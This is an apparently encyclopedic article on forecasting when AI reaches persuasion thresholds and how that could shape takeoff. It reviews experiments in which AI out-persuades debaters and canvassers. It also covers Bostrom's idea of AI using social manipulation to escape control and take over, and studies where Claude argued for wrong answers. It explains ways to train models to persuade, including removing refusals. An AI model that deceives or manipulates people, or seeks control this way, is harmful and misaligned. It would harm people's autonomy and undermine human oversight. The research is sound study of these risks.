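# Forecasting AI Capability Thresholds: Persuasion and Its Effect on Takeoff

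## What capability thresholds, AI persuasion and takeoff are

Forecasting AI capability thresholds means estimating when AI systems will reach particular levels of skill at particular tasks, such as writing software, breaking into computers or changing people's minds. AI does not improve evenly, so a system may pass the best humans at one task well before it matches ordinary people at another. Some forecasters expect persuasion to be among the first tasks at which AI surpasses the best humans. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that superhuman persuasion would come well before superhuman general intelligence, a prediction cited in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025). If he is right, AI will for a time be more persuasive than any human but still unable to do everything else that people do. What happens in that period could affect how fast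 AI develops afterwards and who controls it.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a specified level of performance on a specified kind of task. People expect that crossing it will change what AI can bring about. In their safety policies, AI companies use the term for the point at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve company policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the independent AI evaluator METR, contain such thresholds. These thresholds usually cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Only some companies evaluate persuasion.

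A usable threshold has three parts: a task, a group of humans to compare with, and a margin by which the AI must match or beat that group. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose much the same procedure for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. They would give a system and a group of people the same tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. Their comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. An older Google DeepMind scale, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), uses skilled adults instead. It labels the 50th percentile "competent", the 90th "expert" and the 99th "virtuoso", while a "superhuman" system has to outperform everyone. A system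 at the 90th percentile of adults in general could easily fall below the median of skilled adults, so the date when AI reaches a given percentile can differ considerably between the two groups. The "superhuman" level is also difficult to measure because, as Burnell and colleagues point out, it is hard to put error bars on a maximum.

Persuasion shows how much depends on these choices. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. The persuasive effect is the average shift in percentage points, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this method on UK policy questions and found that AI was more persuasive than even elite competitive debaters. The examples below use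 the paper's figures and vary one part of the threshold at a time.

- The comparison group: randomly recruited online workers moved people by 4.7 points, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 12.9. An earlier model worth 6 points would have crossed the threshold for the online workers and missed the one for the debaters.
- The margin: AI leads both groups. If the threshold demands twice the human effect, AI has crossed it against the online workers (about 2.7 times) but not against the debaters (about 1.6 times).
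- The task: when the researchers held AI to human typing speed and message length, its lead over debaters who had practised against it vanished. And when they asked people again after a median of ten months, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Anyone who had written "ten points, still there ten months later" into the threshold would still be waiting.

All of this evidence comes from text, so nobody can infer from it when AI will out-persuade a good speaker in the same room, which is a different task with its own threshold.

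### Four levels of persuasion

The scale below is this reference's own. It picks out four thresholds that forecasters tend to run together.

1. Equal to ordinary people. An AI argues for a policy in a chat window and moves its partner about as far as a randomly recruited online worker would, or roughly 5 points in the experiment above.
2. Better than experts in text conversation. The same AI, in the same chat window, beats champion debaters who have researched the topic and stand to win money.
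3. Large and lasting effects outside experiments. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes describes a possible case in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021): a "companion bot" tailored to one person, who after some months has about even odds of having bonded with it. It then affects that person's opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, and whoever runs it chooses the opinions.
4. Superpersuasion, the ability to bring most chosen people to beliefs or costly acts that no human persuader could bring them to. What Barnes calls "highly competent persuasion" sits at the lower edge. A person hears in advance that the AI may lie and can fake video, talks to it for as long as they like, and has about even odds of coming away trusting it above every other source for the next few days. An AI that could get most of the officials it picked to hand over secrets no human con artist could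 get from them would be well inside the level.

The first two levels describe skill in a single test conversation. Level 3 describes results in the world, which also depend on how many people an AI can reach and how many hours they spend with it. Barnes points out that personal time limits human persuasion. Friends and spouses probably shift people's views far more than canvassers do, but each of them can talk to only so many people. The levels are numbered by ambition, but AI might reach them in a different order. An AI of ordinary skill that talked daily with millions of users might reach level 3 without ever beating a debating champion. A system that wins every short debate might never reach level 3 if its effects fade.

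Other writers draw the lines elsewhere. The blog post *levels of superpersuasion* grades AI mostly by the strength of its influence, from subhuman through "ordinary human", "charismatic leader" and "hypnotic" to "arbitrary behavioural control", where the AI can make a person do anything the body is capable of. Superpersuasion in the sense used here starts somewhere around "hypnotic". The newsletter Import AI (2026) used the word more loosely, in the headline of an issue covering the debater experiments, which are a level 2 result. A forecast of "superhuman persuasion" can therefore refer to level 2 or level 4, which could be many years apart, if level 4 is possible at all.

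### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and bribery

Persuasion is changing what people believe, feel or choose by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's judgement. VentureBeat's *The power of persuasion*, a news report on Google DeepMind research, lists some standard techniques: anchoring people on the first piece of information they see, adding a decoy option to make another look better, leaving out inconvenient facts, and presenting the same outcome as a gain or a loss depending on which works.

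A threshold for manipulation alone is possible in theory but would be difficult to apply, because manipulation is hard to separate from rational persuasion. An advocate who selects true facts to support a case, for example, is doing something between the two. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) also argues that people or AI systems instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix rational and manipulative methods. "Persuasion" here covers both, as it does in most of the research, because attitude scales measure how far someone's view moved, and a half-truth can score as well as a sound argument.

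The term "AI persuasion" excludes coercion, which threatens people if they refuse, and bribery, which pays them to comply. If an AI threatens to publish a clerk's private messages unless he opens a door, he may open it without changing his mind about anything.

This exclusion is a limitation because much human persuasion involves some exchange, as *levels of superpersuasion* observes. A car salesman can offer a ride in a nice car and an employer can offer money and status, but an AI can offer none of these by default. If persuasion depends mostly on exchange, an AI limited to words may stop improving at a roughly human level. An AI with a budget, or one that gives people advice they come to depend on, could gain influence that debate experiments would not detect. A forecast of when AI will reach a persuasion threshold therefore doesn't predict when it will gain power over people in general.

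### Takeoff, its pace and its course

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives workable start and end points. Takeoff starts with an AGI about as intelligent as a median human and ends with artificial superintelligence (ASI), which has superhuman ability across virtually all tasks. An AI that is superhuman in only one domain, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, is not ASI, and neither would be one that is superhuman only at persuasion. AI can therefore cross a persuasion threshold before a takeoff as well as during one.

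The speed of a takeoff is how long it takes, but writers disagree about what counts as fast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days, according to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. His end point, an intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined, is also higher than the one above. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord count days to months as fast, so a six-month takeoff is moderate for Bostrom and fast for them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic output instead, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would be unprecedented in modern economic history.

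Bostrom also has a simple equation for the pace, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* gives as follows:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the AI improves itself, so that optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, because the two increases cancel. Much of the argument over takeoff speed is about which case is more realistic.

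The pace of a takeoff is how quickly capability grows, and its course is who ends up with power. The two need separate names because they can vary separately. For example, people often describe the economist Robin Hanson as expecting a "slow takeoff" because he rejects the idea that one AI project will leave the rest of the world behind. Yet he has argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double in a matter of months, which would be a very fast takeoff with power widely shared. Capability could also grow slowly while one company or government gains most of the influence.

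Center on Long-Term Risk's *A framework for thinking about AI timescales* suggests measuring change in "political time". Ten years of political time is ten times as much change in the relative power of people, institutions and values as an average year brings now. Persuasion could plausibly make a lot of political time pass in very few calendar months, since winning votes, officials and allies changes relative power whether or not anyone has built a better model.

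### Where the idea came from

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes persuasion among the abilities that would help an AI take control of the world. The relevant chapter, as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*, names six such "superpowers": intelligence amplification (improving itself), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI would use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer what people do. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so the comparison group for social manipulation includes every campaign and advertising agency.

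Bostrom did not assume the six skills would develop in a fixed order. An AI with strong research skills might use them to develop social skills, including persuasion. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. His objection also applies to single skills, which is why this report separates level 2 from level 3.

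Later writers asked whether persuasion might matter before any superintelligence existed. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) expected AI persuasion to improve gradually ahead of AGI, and Barnes followed a year later with definitions and odds. She argued that persuasion could arrive early because AI systems can get plenty of feedback on it. A conversation lasts minutes to hours, and people can be asked cheaply afterwards what they think. She calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats at $20 an hour. Planning over months or years gives far less feedback, so it should take longer to train. She also gave reasons to doubt an early arrival. People who were easy for strangers to manipulate would have done badly, so evolution should have left few easy tricks, and the measured effects of political canvassing are small. The feedback may also be unreliable, since what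 people say just after a chat may not be what they believe or act on later.

Barnes gave a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would be technically possible at least a year before long-horizon strategic planning. She gave 30% each for the companion bot and for an "assistant bot" that people trust over their friends and allow to filter their news. These estimates assumed about $100 million of dedicated effort, and she called them "very made-up". She judged the whole threat from persuasion to be perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from AI systems seeking power for themselves. She also thought companions and assistants would need several years to spread and have their effect, so they would matter only if takeoff was fairly slow.

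That last condition makes the date of a threshold worth forecasting. The remaining questions are when AI will reach each of the four levels, and how different the pace or course of a takeoff would be if it reached them a few years sooner or later.

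## Experiments comparing AI with human persuaders

Researchers have compared AI with human persuaders since GPT-3, and for several years the results conflicted. The human persuaders were often ordinary people with little reason to try hard. Between October 2025 and May 2026, a much larger set of experiments tested AI against well-paid experts, and AI beat every group.

### How a persuasion experiment works

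Suppose researchers want to know how well an AI can argue for a higher minimum wage. They randomly assign each participant to talk with the AI, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discusses an unrelated topic. Participants rate their agreement with the policy before and after the conversation.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversations begin. If participants could choose their partner, people who are easy to persuade might choose the AI and make it look more persuasive than it is. A control group is needed because people give slightly different answers when asked twice, even if nobody has argued with them. If agreement rises by 14 points in the AI group and by 1 point in the control group, the AI's persuasive effect is 13 points.

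In practice researchers estimate the effect with a regression. The one that Hackenburg and colleagues used for their debater experiments has roughly this form:

Final attitude = starting attitude + issue + type of partner + number of earlier conversations + individual persuader + individual participant

The "type of partner" term estimates the persuasive effect. The term for the individual persuader guards against overconfidence in that estimate. A thousand conversations held by 56 debaters are still a sample of only 56 debaters, and a few brilliant ones could raise the whole group's average.

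Some experiments compare AI with humans directly, without a control group. They can show which is more persuasive, but not whether either persuaded anyone.

### Results up to 2025

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 people in the United States to debate either another participant or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned topics and sides at random. Each debate lasted about ten minutes and had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

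GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had these details. Participants' odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent were then 81% higher than in a debate between two people (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%), which means GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64% of the comparisons that had a winner. Without the details, the odds were 22% higher than with a human opponent, but the interval ran from 16% lower to 77% higher, so GPT-4 may have been no better. The same details did not measurably help human opponents.

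Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) no longer conclude that personal details gave GPT-4 an extra advantage. Their original paper reported that GPT-4 with these details beat GPT-4 without them. Together with the result above, this looked like evidence that AI is persuasive because it can tailor its arguments. But the comparison contained a calculation error, and *Author Correction* changed its p-value from 0.04 to 0.07.

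Two features of the design make the results hard to compare with later ones. Participants had to argue a side themselves, and they tended to finish closer to that side in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had their personal details. Arguing a side therefore moved people more than most opponents did. The researchers also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which probably made it less persuasive, given what later experiments found about length.

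The human debaters in that experiment earned the same whether or not they persuaded anyone. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025, often cited as Schoenegger et al.) describes an experiment that paid human persuaders for succeeding. In it, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Another 354 people earned bonuses for getting a quiz taker to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same job with other quiz takers, and a control group took the quiz alone.

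Quiz takers chose the answer the persuader argued for in 67.5% of cases when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was a human. These rates include people who would have chosen that answer anyway, so the change in accuracy is more informative. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and to 78.0% when a human did. It fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62.4% when a human did, so Claude's deception lowered accuracy about twice as much as human deception.

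Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by roughly one point per question, while the human persuaders' performance stayed level. Quiz takers seem to have learned to distrust Claude. After they had seen it argue for an answer they were confident was wrong, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. There was no such drop for human persuaders. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but it suggests that an AI people talk to every day could lose influence if they repeatedly catch it arguing for wrong answers, an effect that an experiment with one conversation per topic would not detect.

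Whether AI was more persuasive than humans depended on the model. In a follow-up experiment, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the humans from the first experiment, though it was better at steering people to wrong answers.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled these results with others, covering seven studies with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons between AI and humans. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a difference of only half a point.

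About 76% of the variation in the studies' results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average could hide some settings where AI wins and others where it loses. To identify those settings, Hölbling and colleagues analysed the AI model, the format and the topic together. They found that AI did about half a standard deviation better, relative to humans, in conversations than in single written messages. However, they estimated five coefficients from only 12 results, and they warn that such a model may be fitting noise. The same analysis ranks GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4 at persuasion, which is hard to believe.

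The meta-analysis is better read as a summary of older systems, though people often quote it as showing that AI and humans are equally persuasive. Its literature search ended in May 2025, five of its 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single message rather than a conversation.

### AI against experts

None of this work had compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Hackenburg and colleagues made that comparison in four experiments, in which humans and AIs tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments on attitudes, participants discussed one of ten UK policy questions by text, usually for about 14 minutes. They weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers used six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and instructed them to persuade with information because this had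 worked best in earlier research.

The researchers recruited increasingly strong human opponents. The "random laypeople" were ordinary online workers. To find the "selected laypeople", the researchers ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 workers held 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth back. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions by voting on which ones they could argue best. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

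| Persuaders | Number | Pay and bonuses | Preparation | Effect against control, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | Saw the issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour; same prizes; about £8 more per conversation | 4 days' notice; about 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) |
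| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour; same prizes; about £8.50 more per conversation | 3 weeks' notice; 8 hours of paid research; 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same 56 | As above, with about £10 more per conversation | 16 hours of paid research in total; 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) |
| AI | 6 models | None | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13.9 |

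The figure for AI depends on which experiments are included. Averaging the separate estimates for the first two experiments gives 13.9 points, while the pooled comparisons with debaters and canvassers imply about 12.9. AI's lead over the uncoached debaters is 6.0 points by the first method and 4.6 by the second. Both leads are well above zero, and the ranking is the same either way.

The human range, from ordinary people to the best human experts, is about 5 points wide here. AI is roughly 4 points above the top of that range. Money, selection, training and experience each seem to help people, but by only one or a few points.

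An average could hide a few exceptional people, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates was above AI's, and the highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9. The researchers had adjusted these estimates towards the group average, a standard way to avoid mistaking luck for talent, but one that also makes exceptional persuaders harder to detect. Without the adjustment, three persuaders scored significantly above AI, but about 16 would have done so by chance if every persuader had been as good as AI. Individual skill varied surprisingly little, and among the uncoached debaters the researchers couldn't detect any variation beyond chance.

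AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 participant groups examined. Its lead was more than twice as large among people who began fairly opposed to the policy as among those who already leaned towards it. This matters for campaigns because they need to win over people who don't already agree.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool so they could learn from the AI, as chess and Go players learn from the programs that beat them. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and review their own past conversations, including how far each conversation had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have said next at any point in those conversations.

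After two four-hour training sessions, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and contained more facts, but their effect rose by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance (the interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5). AI was still 4.1 points ahead. Eight hours is not much training, and a year of practice might help more, but the debaters were already experienced competitors and had seen exactly how the AI persuaded people.

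The researchers then handicapped the AI. In the first experiment, debaters had written 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds to do it, whereas AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The researchers could match the debaters' speed by delaying the AI's replies. Length was more difficult, because models told to write about 50 words often wrote more or fewer. So each day the researchers gave each model a new target:

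Next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of conversations completed. Suppose the debaters average 54 words and the AI has averaged 60 over the first half of its conversations. The AI's target for the second half is (54 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 48 words, which brings its overall average back to 54.

Under these limits, the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI in the same experiment.

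Even without its speed advantage, the AI was about as persuasive in text chat as the strongest human group, the coached champions, whose effect was about twice that of the random laypeople. In practice, anyone using AI to persuade people has no reason to slow it down.

### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think longer and faster messages persuade people because such messages contain more claims that a reader could check. They used an automated system to extract the factual claims from each conversation and look them up on the web. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the handicapped AI made about 12.

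Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 10 to 20 claims adds about as much as going from 20 to 40. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders. The number of claims also predicted the effect better than word count.

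Participants' ratings fit this account. When the researchers slowed the AI, people gave ratings about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell half as much, and they found the slowed AI more human-like.

The evidence is indirect because the handicap changed speed, length and the number of claims together, and nobody varied the number of claims alone. One comparison also fits poorly with the idea that making more claims is more persuasive. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made fewer than five afterwards. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Either the debaters made better use of each claim or they did something else that worked.

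Relying too little on facts does not fully explain why humans were less persuasive than AI. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI still led them by 6 points. AI's advantage also did not depend on sounding certain. Liu and colleagues had traced part of Claude's advantage to words such as "absolutely" and "completely", but in the newer experiments AI was more persuasive than people while using fewer of these words.

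More worryingly, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and the number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well than the total number did. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy, since their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

### Donations

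The fourth experiment measured donations, because people might tell a researcher that they agree with something and then do nothing about it. After a conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK, which had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

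AI increased the share of their bonus that participants donated by 21.3 percentage points compared with the control group, and canvassers increased it by 6.6 points, or about 21p and 7p per participant. Import AI reported this gap as 10.8 points, based on the paper's first version, but the revised figure is 14.7. AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

The canvassers were raising money for the charity they knew best, but they had to do it by text chat, which is not how most of them had learned the job. The sums were also tiny, and Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* that the paper therefore substantially overstates its donation result. In addition, the participants had only just received the £1, and giving away a windfall is easier than setting up a monthly payment. The experiment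 shows that AI's advantage extends from stated opinions to small actions, but it provides little evidence about large ones.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the three attitude experiments answered the same questions. About ten months had passed for most of them, and about five months for those who had talked to canvassers or to AI in the third experiment.

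| | Just after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| AI's lead | 5.6 points | 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4) |

AI kept about 14% of its effect and humans about 5%, though the human figure could be zero. AI's effect didn't fade faster than the human effect, as it might have if AI's long, rapid messages had simply overwhelmed people before they could think of objections. The surviving effect is also evidence that participants hadn't just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for months.

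Even so, about six-sevenths of the effect had gone after ten months. If it decayed at a constant rate, it halved roughly every three and a half months. With only one follow-up, nobody can tell whether it faded steadily or dropped sharply in the first week and then levelled off. The difference would greatly affect how often an AI must talk to a person to keep them persuaded.

When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither those who had talked to AI nor those who had talked to canvassers donated detectably more than the control group.

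The researchers preregistered the experiments but not the follow-up. However, people who had talked to AI were about as likely to respond to the follow-up as people who had talked to humans, so selective dropout probably doesn't explain the gap between the two groups.

### What the experiments leave out

All of the comparisons with humans took place in text, and AI's advantage seems to come from how much text it can produce. Much of that advantage could disappear in a spoken conversation, although nobody has run the comparison with experts. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, so in the 95 seconds a debater needed to type 54 words, they could have spoken more than 200. An AI would need about two minutes to say its 294 words aloud.

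A little evidence suggests that AI can persuade by voice. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) includes a test in which 24 people spoke with an AI and changed their views more than a control group did. The participants could also read a transcript as they talked, and the test included no human persuaders for comparison. A face and a voice may help human persuaders less than one would think. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text.

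The chat interface put the human persuaders at a disadvantage because they couldn't paste in prepared material or start typing while they waited for a reply. The researchers had good reasons for these rules, mainly to stop people from pasting in AI-generated text, but a real campaign worker with ready-made answers would be faster. The AI's lead over debaters with such answers might be smaller than 4 to 6 points. The experiments also left out salespeople, negotiators and politicians, who may have skills that debaters and canvassers lack.

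Everyone in the experiments was talking to a stranger. People are often persuaded by friends, relatives or their doctor, and an AI that is more persuasive than an unknown debater might still be less persuasive than someone they know. A long relationship might also increase an AI's persuasiveness more than a human's, since the AI never gets tired or busy, but one 14-minute conversation can't show this.

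The participants had also agreed to take part and received about £12 an hour, so the researchers had secured their attention before the experiment began. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Outside an experiment, a voter may close the chat window after one message instead of reading 37 claims.

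Finally, participants had little at stake. Someone who changed their mind about a policy didn't have to tell their friends or change their vote, and could lose no more money than part of a bonus. These limits mostly affect how far the results apply elsewhere. They give little reason to doubt that AI was more persuasive than humans in the experiment itself, which was large, randomised and mostly planned in advance.

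### Which levels AI has reached

AI has reached level 1, equality with ordinary people. Even when it had to write at human speed and length, its persuasive effect was about twice that of random laypeople. GPT-4 was probably already close in early 2024, when Salvi and colleagues found no clear difference between it and human debaters, even when it had no personal details about its opponents.

AI has also reached level 2, which requires it to beat experts in text conversation. It beat champion debaters who had researched topics of their own choice, and professional canvassers on both policy and fundraising. The debater experiments took place about ten months before the September 2026 follow-up, so AI must have crossed this threshold by around November 2025. It may have done so earlier, but no one had tested it against such strong opponents before.

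The experiments don't show that AI has reached level 3, meaning large and lasting effects outside experiments. They took place entirely inside a paid study, and the effect remaining after ten months was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. They also didn't test repeated conversations over months, which are the most plausible way for AI to reach level 3.

Level 4, superpersuasion, is even further away. An average shift of 13 points usually leaves someone on the same side of an issue or just past the midpoint, and the costliest thing anyone did was give away £1.

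Linch rates AI lower, between the median human and the median professional. He considers a wider set of abilities, including mass persuasion, building relationships and inventing new ideologies, and he gives more weight to how little AI persuasion he sees in the world than to the experiments. His rating is compatible with AI having passed level 2, which covers only text conversations. He also notes that academic studies lag behind the newest models, so the experiments may understate how persuasive AI now is in text conversations.

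## What makes a model more persuasive

There are five obvious ways to make an AI model more persuasive: build a larger one, train it specifically to persuade, give it better instructions, tell it about the person it is trying to persuade, or let it hold a conversation instead of sending one message. Researchers have measured the gain from each. The differences between these gains matter for forecasting because anyone can rewrite a prompt, but only a few companies can afford to build a model ten times larger.

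### Model size

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 25,982 US adults in spring 2024. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten policy issues, such as abolishing the electoral college. Participants read one message and then gave their opinion, while a control group read nothing. Twenty-two of the models had public weights and ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers gave all 22 the same short training in following instructions, so that the results would reflect model size more than differences in later training. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then among the best commercial models.

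A model of average size (38 billion parameters) moved people by 5.8 points, and each tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points. Returns diminish quickly, since going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds as much as going from 70 to 700 billion. The two commercial models were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

The researchers also compared five possible shapes for the curve. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens at the top. It implies that a model 100 times larger than the commercial ones (which they assumed had 300 billion parameters) would gain only 1.25 points. A power law, which never flattens, implies a gain of perhaps 5 points. The two curves predicted the existing models' results almost equally well, with average errors of 1.4 and 1.5 points, so there is little evidence for choosing between forecasts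 that differ fourfold.

One reason to expect flattening is that larger models' advantage may come largely from basic competence. The researchers checked whether each message was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the correct side. Small models often failed, and once the researchers adjusted for these failures, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The commercial models already had perfect scores, so larger models can't score higher. However, the study wasn't designed to establish causes, and the scores may be a proxy for some other ability that also grows with size.

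Holding a conversation requires more of a model than writing 200 coherent words. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in conversations about 707 political issues. About 42,000 people took part, all in the UK, but the paper reports 76,977 participants because it counts some people more than once. It measures a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used in pre-training, when the model learns from a huge body of text. The paper calls this "effective compute" but, unlike most uses of that term, doesn't adjust for better algorithms.

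Across the 17 models without special training in persuasion, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). A flexible curve predicted the results no better than a straight line, so there was no sign of the plateau found for single messages. The gain was 1.83 points among models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way, but only 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85) among models post-trained by their developers. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although outside estimates suggest those models used about 5 and 12 times as much compute, respectively.

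The slope of 2.9 points in the single-message study is per tenfold increase in parameters, while the slope of 1.59 is per tenfold increase in training compute. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). If a developer increases both parameters and tokens tenfold, compute rises a hundredfold, so the 2.9 points become about 1.45 per tenfold increase in compute. If the number of tokens stays the same, the slope remains 2.9.

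### Training a model to persuade

Post-training, which is everything done to a model after pre-training, can matter more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison, although the two probably used the same amount of pre-training compute. Based on the study's trend line, a 160-fold increase in compute would add the same amount. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which change was responsible, or whether the company was trying to make the model more persuasive.

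In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The second method used a reward model, a separate AI trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose one to send.

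Imitation added a negligible 0.3 points to two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. The reward model added 2.3 points to a starting effect of 7.3. It made the 8-billion-parameter model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had used about 50 times as much compute. A group that can't afford to train a large model could therefore still have a persuasive one. The reward model added less, about 0.6 points, to models that their developers had already finished, possibly because those models drafted very similar replies and left it little to choose from.

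These experiments support part of Barnes's 2021 argument that persuasion would be easy to train because feedback is easy to collect. The reward model used about one five-hundredth of the 30 million conversations in her estimate, so the study can't show what a determined effort on the scale she estimated would achieve.

A newer experiment found the opposite result for imitation. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, took a version of Llama 3.1 8B and trained it in three stages, testing it after each:

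1. They trained it on conspiracy websites, because the original model refused requests to make text more persuasive.
2. They fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments.
3. They used preference optimization, which shows the model pairs of arguments and trains it to favour the one that had changed more minds.

In the test, 835 Americans read texts on ten issues. Attitudes shifted 73% more after the second stage than after the first, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The third stage added almost nothing (0.03 standard deviations).

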